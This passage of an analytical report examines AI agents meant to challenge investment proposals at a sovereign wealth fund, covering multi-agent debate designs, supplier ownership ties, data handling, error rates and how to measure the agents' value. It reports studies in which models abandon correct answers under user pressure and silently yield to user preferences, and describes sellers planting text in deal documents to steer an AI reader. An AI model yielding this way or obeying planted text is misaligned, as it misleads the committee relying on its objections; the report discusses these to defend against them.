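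Xiao and colleagues tested their system on share prices from January to March 2024. They reported gains of 26.6% on Apple, 24.4% on Google and 23.2% on Amazon. Holding the shares throughout would have returned -5.2%, 7.8% and 17.1%. Three shares over three months are a small sample, and some of the figures are hard to believe. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to how much it fluctuates, was 8.2 for Apple. The researchers describe anything above 3 as excellent, and attribute their result to a period with few setbacks. They also give a yearly return of 30.5% for Apple, although a gain of 26.6% every three months would compound to more than 150% a year.

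Even if the gains are real, they don't show that the bear agent helped. Xiao and colleagues compared the whole system with simple trading rules, but isolating the bear agent's effect would have required comparing it with the same system without the debate. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026) raises this problem for financial multi-agent systems generally, since their results may come from richer information or better risk controls. According to a survey, *Agentic Trading* (2026), researchers also need to rule out that several agents do better because they use more computing power than one.

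The remaining design is a panel of specialists. Zhao and colleagues use three agents, which study a company's accounts, the news about it and its share price. Each speaks at least twice, and the discussion continues until all of them agree whether to buy or sell. A sovereign wealth fund might prefer specialists in valuation, law, the market and politics. A political specialist is plausible, since the World Economic Forum's article on Mubadala's approach mentions geopolitical risk among the things AI can analyse during due diligence.

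A panel can find problems that a generalist would miss, but somebody has to combine its objections. Suppose the legal agent discovers that the lift company's largest customers may cancel their contracts if the company changes hands. A good summary would connect this with the valuation agent's doubts about growth, because cancellations would slow growth further. A single score would hide the connection. In *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026), a final agent reads the specialists' reports and gives each share a score from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. If a fund averaged four specialists' scores on that scale, three scores of 80 and a 10 from the legal agent would come to 62.5, a mild recommendation to buy despite the risk of losing the largest customers.

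Asking the specialists to agree causes a different problem, because language models tend to give way to one another. Huang and colleagues saw this in a five-round debate among four agents. The agents first proposed keeping between 10% and 50% of the money in cash, and ended between 55% and 61%. In debates between two agents, the researchers limited the damage by allowing each agent to change no more than 10% of its portfolio per revision. This raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.14 across 35 market scenarios, but the benefit almost vanished with a third agent.

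Collecting the objections before the specialists read each other's is probably safer. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a partial version of this, in which 21 portfolio agents review one another's proposals and the system releases all the reviews at once, before the agents vote. A risk agent comments on every proposal but has no vote, so it has no preferred proposal to defend.

A system can also include an agent that raises risks but isn't allowed to oppose the recommendation. In Cai and colleagues' system, five specialists produce a report with a recommendation, and a "Skeptic" agent then adds risks and ways to limit them. No agent may reverse the recommendation, and if the changes damage the report's main conclusions, the system restores the original. The debate stage raised the reports' marks from 3.39 to 3.58 out of 4 in a test where GPT-4o both wrote and graded them. But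 a fund that bought such a system would get a list of risks with every proposal and never a recommendation to refuse one. Before buying, a committee should ask whether the agent can recommend rejecting a deal.

The published tests don't show which design is best. One design that looks promising has specialist agents work independently, then has one agent write the objection and another check it. This keeps different views separate and still gives the committee a single argument to consider, but the combination would need its own test on real proposals.

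### From listed shares to private deals

Most of these systems choose listed shares, and testing them in a rising market can mislead. Zhao and colleagues tried their agents on 15 technology shares over four months from February 2024. The panel with ordinary instructions beat a portfolio of all 15, but the one with instructions to avoid risk trailed it, because technology shares rose strongly. A challenging agent would also look bad in this test, because almost every refusal looks like a mistake when prices are rising. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes short, rising test periods and tests on data the model has already seen in training as known flaws in this research.

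Huang and colleagues' test is more informative because it covers 12 quarters, including the falling market of 2022. Debate seemed to help mainly by limiting losses. In three contrasting scenarios, a debate among three agents reduced the largest fall in the portfolio's value from 9.7% with a single agent to 5.3%. Across the larger set of runs, however, the agents' portfolios beat an equal split among the available shares only a third of the time, so debate did not make them good at choosing shares. The researchers suggest that the agents had little chance of doing better because they read only public information, which share prices already reflect.

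This reason applies less to private deals. The deal team may have contracts and customer records that few other investors have seen, and the price comes from a negotiation with the seller. A careful reader could therefore find something the price doesn't reflect, such as the cancellation clause in the lift example. Tests on shares may understate how much an agent can help a committee with these deals.

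The one test here on private companies gives no sign of that, however. Bae and colleagues started with 3,441 start-ups from the watchlists of five venture capital funds and kept 259 after removing those that were unsuitable or lacked reliable historical data. They counted a start-up as a success if it later raised another large round of funding, and about a quarter did. On the 130 start-ups held back for the final test, the system scored 0.242 on a measure of how well it ranked successes above failures, while a random order would score about 0.25. The researchers conclude that the system matches human investors, but the humans had backed only six of the 259 companies, two of them successfully, which is far too few for a comparison.

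Start-ups are hard to assess because they have little history and their success depends heavily on luck. A company like the lift business has years of accounts and existing customers, so an agent has more to work with. It will still come across many claims for which it has no independent evidence. In such a deal, its most useful output may be a list of documents for the team to obtain before the committee meets, starting with the largest customers' contracts.

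## The software, the data and the companies behind it

If Inception adapted an existing product for the fund, it was probably (In)Alpha, its software for large investors. Microsoft listed (In)Alpha in its online marketplace in June 2025 as a tool for "investment committees and managers" that brings together data from separate systems. *Abu Dhabi's Inception releases Agentic AI products for Microsoft* (Shyam, 2025) describes the intended customers as institutional investors that handle mergers and acquisitions.

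### What (In)Alpha offers investors

Bain & Company, which agreed in October 2025 to offer (In)Alpha to its clients, gave the fullest list of the software's uses. It said the software covers the whole life of an investment: finding and screening possible deals, due diligence, support for the investment committee, and monitoring after the purchase. For the lift company in the earlier example, the software might pick the company out of several hundred maintenance firms, search its contracts for unusual terms, prepare material for the committee, and later compare actual earnings with the forecast.

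This reading of the list is a guess, because Bain and Inception gave no more detail. Neither mentioned software that argues against a deal. The nearest claim is on a product page. G42's *Inception* promises better decisions "while reducing biases and maximizing returns" but doesn't explain whose biases or how they are reduced. Committee support could mean anything from a summary to a full opposing case. (In)Alpha may need only new instructions to produce objections, so their absence from the sales material is weak evidence that it can't.

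There are no published results for (In)Alpha. When Inception's chief executive, Ashish Koshy, promoted seven of its products in September 2025, he quoted savings from the procurement software but, in Shyam's account, named no customer or result for (In)Alpha. Bain's involvement suggests that a firm with long experience of advising investors thought it could sell the product. But Bain stands to gain from those sales, so its praise isn't independent evidence that the product works.

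In October 2025 Inception also agreed a memorandum of understanding with Kensho, the AI unit of the financial data company S&P Global. Such memorandums usually commit neither side to much. This one covers joint research, AI products for financial institutions and "data retrieval agents", according to Mid-East.Info's *Inception and Kensho Announce Strategic Collaboration to Build Smarter AI Solutions* (2025). The companies didn't announce a licence for Inception to use S&P's data, though they may have agreed one separately.

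A data retrieval agent takes a question in ordinary language, such as what buyers have recently paid for lift maintenance companies, and fetches the figures from a database. This would give an agent that challenges proposals a source besides the seller and the deal team, though it would help less with small private companies.

### Whether (In)Alpha is behind MAIA or the Sharjah agents

No known source connects (In)Alpha with the agents Maria Sanchez described in Sharjah, or with MAIA. Entrepreneur's *UAE Accelerates AI Strategy with Major Economic Ramifications* quotes Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, calling MAIA "our proprietary, AI-enabled platform". "Proprietary" suggests MAIA isn't a standard product any investor can buy, but an outside company could still have built it for Mubadala, perhaps from parts of (In)Alpha.

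In May 2026, five months before the Sharjah panel, Solutions+ (2026) announced that it would lead the delivery of Inception's AI products across the Mubadala group. Solutions+ is a Mubadala company that provides digital and office services. Koshy said the deal "deepens our reach" in the group, which implies that Inception already had customers there. Those customers may have been companies that Mubadala owns, though, and a sale to one of them wouldn't show that the fund's investment committee used the software. Solutions+ also has its own AI platform, WEAVE AI, so it is another possible builder of MAIA.

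Inception may instead have built the fund's agents from scratch. In July 2026, Koshy said the company now ships products in three weeks, down from a year (Zaman, 2026, *Inception42, Microsoft partner to scale agentic AI from pilots to UAE operations*). He also named investment and energy as its two main sectors. Sanchez was more cautious, stressing in Sharjah how much work it takes to turn a prototype into a dependable application. If both were right, a fund could have received its first agents within weeks and spent far longer making them reliable.

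### From Inception to Inception42

Inception began as a research institute, moved into selling AI products, and renamed itself Inception42 in June 2026. Alan Griffin, its head of marketing, said in Campaign Middle East's *G42's Inception rebrands to Inception42* that the company "had evolved faster than its brand". It now presents itself as a supplier of "sovereign agentic AI", meaning agents that run under the control of the customer's country.

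The new name, Inception42, is easy to confuse with Core42, another G42 company. Inception42 makes the agents, and Core42 provides the computing they run on. Descriptions of a single system can mention both, as in the arrangement with Microsoft.

### How the Microsoft arrangement works

In July 2026, Inception42 and Microsoft agreed to connect their systems so that an agent built in one also works in the other. A request passes through four parts.

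| Part | Supplier | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft | AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and Word, where staff ask for an agent's work and read the result |
| Catalyst | Inception42 | Platform on which an organisation builds, runs and monitors its agents |
| Compass | Core42 | Service that gives the agents access to language models |
| Computing in the UAE | Core42 | Chips and storage that run the models |

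Suppose a committee member opens Teams and asks for the case against the lift company. Copilot passes the request to Catalyst, where the agent looks up the proposal and the contracts. To interpret a passage or write an argument, the agent sends the text through Compass to a language model on Core42's computers. The objection then appears in Teams. Koshy told Zaman that this saves people from learning a new system. Busy members may also be more likely to request an objection if it takes only one message.

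Microsoft rents out the computers, supplies the program that staff see, and has engineers who help customers put agents into use. If the fund's agents ran on this arrangement, it would be fair to credit both companies with deploying them. But neither company has named a wealth fund as a user, and Catalyst customers don't have to use Copilot.

### Where a confidential document goes

Inception hasn't published how documents move through (In)Alpha, or confirmed that (In)Alpha runs on Catalyst. The best available guide is InceptionClaw, an AI assistant for executives and officials that the company launched in May 2026. It runs on Catalyst and uses models from Compass, according to G42's *Inception launches InceptionClaw, a sovereign AI super assistant*. If a fund's challenging agent worked the same way, the lift company's contracts would move through it roughly as follows.

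The originals would stay in the fund's own files, perhaps in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing documents. InceptionClaw can connect to SharePoint, and Catalyst works with the data sources an organisation already has. The agent would probably search a second copy, split into short passages. Where that copy is stored depends on whether the fund runs Catalyst in its own building, in a "sovereign cloud" (rented computing under local control) or in an ordinary public cloud. Inception says that Catalyst processes all data inside the country. With a public cloud, that is only possible if the provider's computers are in the UAE. Inception's statement may not cover storage, and the companies didn't explain where backups go or when the system deletes them.

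To interpret a contract, the agent has to send passages of it to a language model. *InceptionClaw launched at MIITE* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that InceptionClaw was using "Compass GPT-5.x models" at its launch. GPT-5 is a family of models from the American company OpenAI. Chandan Rajah, Inception's senior vice-president for technology, said the models run on G42's computers in Core42. He called the product "fully homegrown", which fairly describes where it runs but not the model. The state oil company ADNOC has chosen a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI's models will run on computing that G42 provides in the UAE (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*). A wealth fund could do the same, but the accounts of these systems leave open whether OpenAI's staff can see anything the models read there.

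InceptionClaw has identity and access controls, but the fund still has to decide who gets which permissions, including whether the deal team can see the agent's objections before the meeting. There is also a legal risk. Inception42 says that Catalyst joins an organisation's data into an "AI Brain". If another team at the fund has learned in confidential talks that a listed lift manufacturer is about to be sold, and the agent can search that team's files, its objection may mention the sale and give inside information to people who aren't allowed to have it. To prevent this, the agent should have access only to files that everyone who will read the objection is allowed to see. Catalyst's permissions also stop protecting an objection once a committee member pastes it into an email.

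The system would also keep a record, because InceptionClaw has audit trails and a monitoring screen called the Catalyst Command Centre, where an organisation can follow what the assistant does. Middle East AI News' *Inception launches sovereign AI super assistant for enterprise* describes the trails as "tamper-proof" and reports that people have to approve certain actions. For an agent that challenges investment proposals, the record should include its instructions as well as its answers. Someone who wants a deal approved could weaken every objection by changing a sentence in the instructions, and nobody would notice from the answers alone.

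Such a record would be highly sensitive because it would hold the fund's doubts, prices and negotiating limits in one place. The companies haven't explained how long Catalyst keeps its logs, how much of the documents' text the logs contain, or whether employees of Inception42 or Core42 can open them. Copilot may keep a separate history under Microsoft's terms. A fund would presumably settle these points in its contracts, which outsiders don't see.

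### Why a state fund wants its data kept in the country

The most immediate reason is price, because the lift company's owner would hardly accept $1,000m if it learned that the fund was willing to pay $1,100m. A rival bidder could use the same information to offer slightly more. These risks apply to any investor, but a state fund's files can also reveal government plans, for example to secure a supply of metals or gain influence over a foreign port. A foreign government might want that information, or might order a supplier to cut off the service during a dispute. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft and G42's Inception42 Join Forces on Enterprise Agentic AI* reports that Gulf governments increasingly require sensitive data, including financial data, to stay within their borders.

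Keeping the computers in the UAE helps with these problems but doesn't solve them. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. How much of the data on Core42's computers they could demand depends on what Microsoft and OpenAI can access there. When G42 launched its "Digital Embassies" plan, it said that a state could keep full legal authority over its data wherever the computers are (G42, 2026). If location doesn't determine control, a state could also lack full control over data on computers at home.

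The United States already takes a close interest in G42's computers because they contain advanced American chips that are subject to export restrictions. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system, a "common operating picture", according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The system would let American officials check that nobody was using G42's computers in breach of export rules. A later State Department statement more tentatively described G42 and its American partners as still "exploring" the system, as Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports. Neither account suggests that officials would read customers' documents, but such a system could show who uses the computers and how heavily, which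 a fund might also want to keep private.

### Who owns the suppliers

Microsoft bought a stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in April 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other important systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed an assurance agreement, drawn up with the American and Emirati governments, on security and the responsible use of AI. The Next Web reports that G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei before the deal, and that the agreement gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 uses its technology.

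Mubadala is also a shareholder in G42, as is the American private equity firm Silver Lake. The public reports don't give the size of Mubadala's stake. Mubadala and G42 have built several companies together, including the data centre operator Khazna, the healthcare group M42 and the satellite company Space42, according to TRENDS MENA.

Mubadala and G42 are the founding partners of MGX, their most relevant joint venture, which invests in AI. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that MGX has raised almost $50 billion for a single fund. It owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed chairs both MGX and G42. When MGX was set up, Al Mubarak became its vice-chair, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, joined the board. MGX's chief executive came from Mubadala, where he had run direct investments.

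G42's ownership may soon change. In July 2026 the United States relaxed its export rules for the UAE, and Al Bayan, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. On 3 September Al Bayan, citing Bloomberg, reported that G42 was holding exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg then reported that the talks included selling a majority of the company to Americans. The apparent reason is that G42 can buy advanced American chips without a licence only until about April 2027 unless it changes its corporate structure. It could take an American majority shareholder or set up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment, and the reports describe no final decision.

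An American majority would make Mubadala's stake less important. But it could bring G42's computers more firmly under American law, which would weaken one of the main reasons for a state fund to choose them.

### If the fund is Mubadala

If the fund that Sanchez described is Mubadala, it owns part of the company that supplies the agents challenging its deals. Mubadala would then have a financial reason to choose Inception over a better supplier and to praise the agents afterwards. This is a reason to discount its executives' praise a little, but not to dismiss it, because G42 is probably a small part of the fund's holdings and bad investments would cost the fund far more than good publicity could earn.

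For most deals, the ownership tie should have little effect on the agents' objections, since nobody at G42 gains if Mubadala overpays for a lift company. Deals in AI are harder. Suppose a team proposes to buy a data centre whose largest tenant is G42. One reasonable objection might be that G42 depends on American export permissions and could lose them. G42, which built the agent, would then be supplying an argument against its own creditworthiness. Or the team might propose to buy more shares in OpenAI, and the agent might run on an OpenAI model. There is no public evidence that the agents object less strongly to such deals, but there is also no public test that would reveal it. This matters because AI is one of the areas in which Abu Dhabi is investing most heavily.

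G42 might also learn too much about Mubadala's plans. Its employees may maintain the system that holds them, and G42 helped found MGX, an investment company that looks for AI deals. If Mubadala were considering a competitor of G42, or a company that MGX also wanted, those employees could see the price Mubadala had in mind and its doubts about the deal. The risk would remain if ADIA were the customer, because Sheikh Tahnoun chairs both ADIA and G42.

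For ordinary deals, a partly owned supplier may be no more compromised than the fund's own staff, since every objector depends on somebody. An analyst at the fund gets a salary and perhaps a bonus from it, and may hesitate to attack a deal that the chief executive likes, whereas an agent has no career to protect. Outside advisers can be worse than staff, because a bank paid only when a purchase goes through has an obvious reason to support it.

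It is less convincing for deals that involve G42 or its partners. A fund employs many analysts with different loyalties, so one may speak up when the others don't. A single agent with a blind spot would miss the same problems in every proposal of that kind. The committee would also have more trouble noticing the blind spot, because members know which colleagues are close to G42 but may not know who wrote the agent's instructions.

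The fund can reduce these risks while keeping the supplier. It can write the agent's instructions itself, keep the log of any changes, and run Catalyst in its own building so that fewer outsiders can reach the documents. For AI deals, it can get a second objection from an outside analyst, or from a model and software made by companies in which neither Mubadala nor MGX has a stake. Such a model may be hard to find because MGX owns shares in three of the leading American developers, but the fund could use one of Google's models or an open model that it runs itself.

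Software can't fix the conflicts of interest of the people involved. Al Mubarak attends Mubadala's investment committee and became vice-chair of MGX when it was founded with G42. When a deal affects either company, the committee should know about those positions, and a member who holds one could leave the decision to others. Mubadala may already require this, as many investors do. It would be just as necessary if a junior analyst, rather than an AI agent, had written the objection.

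## Errors the agents make and how to measure their worth

An AI agent can be wrong about a deal even when nobody behind it has a stake in the outcome. Waleed Al Muhairi admits that MAIA can be wrong, but neither Mubadala nor Inception has published an error rate. The best evidence comes from tests of the general-purpose language models on which such agents run, and it goes out of date quickly. According to TechInsider's *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*, Stanford researchers found that almost half of the known weaknesses they tracked had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. The newest models hardly ever invent a reference. But three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with the user, which is a particular problem in an agent meant to challenge proposals.

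### Invented and misread figures

A language model produces likely text, so it can invent a plausible number to fill a gap in the documents. It can also misread a number, because financial documents contain many figures with nearly the same name. As *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) points out, a figure may cover only the parent company, and it may refer to the month so far, the year so far or the last twelve months. An agent that mistakes the parent company's earnings for the whole group's will accuse the deal team of inflating earnings. Invented and misread numbers both look as exact as correct ones.

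In the investment memos that Luo and colleagues checked, wrong values made up between 61% and 88% of the contradicted claims, depending on the agent. Miscalculated growth rates made up another 6% to 25%. Contradicted claims were rare, but about four in ten memos had at least one because each memo made so many claims. If a share *p* of claims is wrong and errors occur independently, the chance that a text with *n* claims contains at least one is:

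1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If errors are independent, a memo with 50 claims and an error rate of 1.2% per claim has a 45% chance of containing at least one error, slightly above what the researchers found for most of the agents. With ten claims the chance is only 11%, which is a good reason to keep objections to a page. Errors by OpenAI's Codex were clustered. Its memos made about 63 claims each, of which 1.8% were wrong, so about two thirds of the memos would have contained an error if errors were independent. Only 37% did, but those averaged three errors each. If the committee finds one wrong figure in an objection, it should therefore suspect the others.

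Models have more trouble with spreadsheets than with text. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on spreadsheets that copied the layouts of eight real ones from private equity funds but contained invented companies. One question, for example, was which company had the most debt relative to its earnings. The best configuration got about one question in six wrong. On the largest spreadsheet, with 152 companies, accuracy averaged 49%, though some of the models were very old. The models received the spreadsheets as text and had to do the arithmetic themselves.

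Other tests let agents use tools. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranks models on a financial analyst's research tasks. *FrontierFinance* (2026) had experts grade financial models built by people and by AI agents. In *BuySideFlow* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents used a financial database to answer 408 research questions in Chinese, adapted from the work of professional investors.

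| Test | Date | Task | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | November 2026 | Financial analysts' research tasks | 69.5% |
| Bo and colleagues | November 2026 | Historical research questions | 36.8% |
| *FrontierFinance* | April 2026 | Building financial models | 70.9% |
| Ravnik and colleagues | March 2026 | Questions about private equity spreadsheets | 82.4% |

The scores aren't comparable because the tasks and the marking differ. The newest models don't always do best. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's ranking, while OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra scored 60.8%, behind several much cheaper models. A fund should test models on its own kind of work before choosing one.

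Human experts also make mistakes. In *FrontierFinance* they scored 77.2%, only six points more than GPT-5.4, and took 18 hours per task, compared with one hour for the agent. At that speed, a fund can have the agent build a valuation three times and check any figure that differs between versions. This catches occasional errors but not those the model makes every time.

An agent that challenges a deal also has to do some of the tasks that models do worst. *Fin-RATE* (2026) tested 17 models on company filings. Accuracy was 18.6% lower on questions that followed one company over several years than on questions about a single document, and 14.4% lower on questions that compared companies. The case against the lift company depended on both kinds of analysis. It used five years of past growth and the prices of three similar businesses, so a person should check those figures first.

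### Objections that fit any deal

An agent that finds no specific fault in a proposal can fall back on warnings that apply to every deal. Nobody seems to have counted such generic warnings in investment work, but researchers have counted them in reviews of scientific papers. There, too, AI models have to find weaknesses in a long document written by people who want approval.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) searched reviews of machine learning papers for stock criticisms, such as the request for a "comparison with more recent work". Each model reviewed 50 papers. The most frequent stock phrase appeared in 37 of the reviews by a Llama model (74%), 24 of those by a Qwen model (48%) and 8 of those by a GPT model (16%). No phrase appeared in more than 14 of 192 human reviews (7%). The choice of model makes a big difference, though even the GPT model repeated itself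 more than the human reviewers did.

A fund can run the same count on its agent's objections. It can also remove the names from an objection and ask an analyst which of three proposals it belongs to. If the analyst can't tell, the objection is probably too general to help anyone decide. A frequent objection may still be correct, though, since overpaying is a common way to lose money.

### Giving way when the deal team pushes back

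Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. The usual explanation is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people like to hear that they are right. If the deal team replied in a committee meeting that contracts in the new cities already secure the lift company's growth, a sycophantic agent would withdraw its objection without asking to see the contracts.

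The most worrying figures come from *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, September 2026), in which an AI model played a user who firmly believes something false and raises a new argument in every message, for up to 25 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed the false belief on 25% of the 100 factual questions within five turns and on 65% within 25. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the worst of the four commercial models, did so on 51% within five turns and 97% within 25. These totals include the 2% to 8% of questions that the models got wrong from the start.

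In Tang and colleagues' test, emotional appeals were the tactic most often followed by a weaker answer. MAIA may be open to such appeals too, even though Al Muhairi told The National that it is "completely unemotional". A model without feelings has still learned from human text how people respond to a hurt or frustrated speaker.

That test used questions about everyday facts, and few deal teams would argue with a model for 25 turns. Tests on finance give more reassuring results about open disagreement. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models questions about company filings, told them their answers were wrong, and had them try again. GPT-5.2 went from 87% correct to 91%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 89% to 83%. When the user also proposed a wrong answer, GPT-5.2 stayed at 87% but Opus 4.5 fell to 69%. Models may hold out better on such questions because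 they can check the figure in the document.

Background information about the user reduced accuracy far more. When the researchers added invented beliefs and preferences that conflicted with the right answer, accuracy fell to 49% for GPT-5.2, to 55% for Opus 4.5, and from 83% to 24% for Gemini 3 Pro. The models usually did not mention this influence. At a fund, the equivalent might be an email in the deal folder from a senior executive saying how much he likes the company. When another model removed such material beforehand, the three scores recovered to 67%, 71% and 61%, still well below where they started.

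A model can change its answer when questioned, even if the question adds no new information. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine, then asked "Are you sure?", and 4% to 11% of the answers changed. Results vary a lot with the model and the wording. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models tested gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate change, mostly at the first objection. When he tried something similar on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only one of the three gave in.

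An agent that never changed its mind would be no better, because the deal team will sometimes be right. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a rule for when pushback helps. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The change in accuracy is:

(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

Pushback therefore helps only if *a* is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*). Suppose 80% of an agent's objections are right, and under pressure it drops a fifth of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. The threshold is 71%, so the discussion lowers the agent's accuracy from 80% to 74%. An agent that is usually right has more right objections to drop. In the paper's tests on two small models, one became more accurate on science questions and the other slightly less accurate, though that drop could be due to chance.

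A fund can measure *c* and *k* by having a colleague argue against objections already known to be right or wrong. In live use, the agent should put its objection in writing before the team replies, and withdraw it only when the team produces a document that answers it. The committee should see both the original and revised objections. The agent's reasoning is also worth logging where the supplier makes it available. In Tang and colleagues' test, the reasoning a model produced as it gave in still contained the correct answer in 50% to 89% of the cases where that reasoning could be read.

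### Blind spots shared with the deal team

If the deal team used a language model to write its proposal and the challenging agent runs on the same model, the agent may accept the proposal's mistaken assumption about how fast the lift market will grow. This can also happen with different models if both rely on the seller's market report. The committee then takes the lack of objection as independent confirmation of the growth forecast.

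Using another company's model provides only a partly independent opinion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models, a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini, on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. Among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. By a standard formula for equally good forecasters, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

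Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. Both studies used models older than today's, and forecasting questions differ from due diligence, so the exact figures may not apply here. Still, a fund that wants a second opinion would probably gain more from new information than from a second model. Calling ten of the lift company's customers would supply facts that neither the team's model nor the agent's could have read.

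An agent may also miss errors when it checks its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave errors in their own text that they would correct in a user's. The "blind spot" averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. This is less of a problem when the agent reads a proposal drafted by the same model, because the proposal reaches it as somebody else's text. The agent's own objection should likewise go to the checker in a new conversation that doesn't show who wrote it.

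### Text in documents that steers the agent

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can mistake part of a document for an instruction. A seller's document might contain a passage, meant for AI readers rather than people, that asks for a favourable assessment. The agent could then soften an objection or leave out a topic, and the committee would see only a deal with few problems. The risk is greater for private deals because the seller supplies many of the documents and has an obvious motive.

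Reviewers of scientific papers have the same problem, and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) made resistance to such text one of its tests of AI reviewers. There are no public figures for investment agents. The results on user preferences suggest that models are easily influenced, since irrelevant remarks lowered their accuracy even when they came through a lookup tool the agent had called. Even without cheating, a seller could push an agent in the same direction with two hundred pages of enthusiastic marketing.

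The fund can use software to compare the text the agent receives with what a person sees on the page, and flag any difference. It can also run the analysis twice, once with the seller's descriptive material and once with only the accounts and contracts. If a serious objection appears only in the second run, somebody should find out why. The agent shouldn't have permission to send files or approve anything, so a successful manipulation can at worst spoil one report.

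### Why an objector has to discriminate

Suppose a fund considers 100 proposals, of which 20 would fail and 80 would do well. Its agent raises a serious objection to 16 of the 20 bad deals and to 24 of the 80 good ones.

| | Would fail | Would do well | Total | Share that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent objects | 16 | 24 | 40 | 40% |
| Agent doesn't object | 4 | 56 | 60 | 6.7% |

Most of the objections are false alarms, but they are still informative. A deal's risk of failure is 20% before the committee hears from the agent. It rises to 40% if the agent objects and falls to 6.7% if it doesn't.

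A second agent objects to 90% of both good and bad deals. It catches 18 of the 20 bad ones, more than the first agent did, but it also objects to 72 good ones. Of its 90 objections, 20% are right, and of the ten deals it lets through, 20% fail, so the committee learns nothing about a deal's risk from whether the agent objects. An agent's worth depends on how much more often it objects to bad deals than to good ones. The first agent objects to 80% of bad deals and 30% of good ones, a ratio of 2.7, while the second agent's ratio is 1.

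An agent ordered to argue against every proposal is in the second position by design. To leave it, the agent has to grade how serious each objection is, so that the fund can count only the serious ones. Few published results show whether agents can do this well. In the start-up test described earlier, Bae and colleagues' system ranked successes above failures no better than chance.

Even the first agent would be dangerous with a veto. If a failed deal loses $100m and a good one earns $50m, rejecting all 40 deals avoids $1,600m in losses and gives up $1,200m in gains. If a good deal earns $80m, the fund gives up $1,920m and would be better off ignoring the agent. It makes more sense to treat a serious objection as a reason for another week of work, because a wrong objection then wastes only that week.

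### Why a fund can hardly measure this

To fill in that table, a fund has to know how its deals turned out. If the committee considers 20 large deals a year, it needs five years to reach 100, and perhaps another five to see the results. By then the fund will have replaced the model many times, so the measurement will apply to an agent it no longer uses.

Even 100 known outcomes may be too few to distinguish a weak agent from one with no skill, though they are enough for the agent in the table. A weaker agent might object to 12 of the 20 bad deals and 32 of the 80 good ones. Of the deals it objected to, 27% would fail, against 14% of the others. An agent with no skill would show a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten.

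The outcomes are also incomplete, because the fund never owns the companies it rejects. If the committee rejects the deals with the most convincing objections and approves those where the objections seem weak, only the weak objections get tested, and the agent looks worse than it is. The agent also looks worse if its objection leads the team to negotiate the lift company's price down to $850m and the deal does well, because the record then shows an objection to a good deal. Tracking rejected companies under other owners helps a little, but another buyer pays a different price and may run the company differently.

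Testing the agent on old deals whose results the fund already knows can overstate its skill, because a model trained on text written after a deal may remember how it ended. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that training data often contain both the original news and later articles about what followed, so a model learns the event and its outcome together. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) presents a method that weakens the influence of such memories. In simulated trading of five large companies' shares, the correction to average returns reached −67.1% for the most affected of five small models. For the three larger ones, returns in 2025, a period outside the models' training data, barely changed, which suggests that the method removed memory more than skill.

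Memory is probably a smaller problem with obscure private companies, because little has been written about them. But a sovereign wealth fund's large purchases make the news, and a model may recognise the sale of a well-known airport even with the names removed.

The documents can also reveal the answer. Bo and colleagues audited 380 runs in which agents had given an acceptable answer to a historical question, and found that 193 of the runs (51%) broke rules limiting agents to what was known at the time. Typical errors were using an annual report published in March for a decision made the previous December, and building a list of past companies from those still listed, which leaves out the ones that disappeared. Mubadala's planned document platform would be a good source of old proposals, but it would carry the same risk, so a test would have to block everything written after each decision.

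Past deals that closed after the model's training ended would give the cleanest test, but they are too recent to have results. A fund could use an older model with an earlier training cut-off, though it would then be testing a weaker agent than the one it uses.

### What a fund can measure instead

A fund can learn much without waiting for outcomes, provided it sets the criteria before seeing the results, as Maria Sanchez advised in Sharjah.

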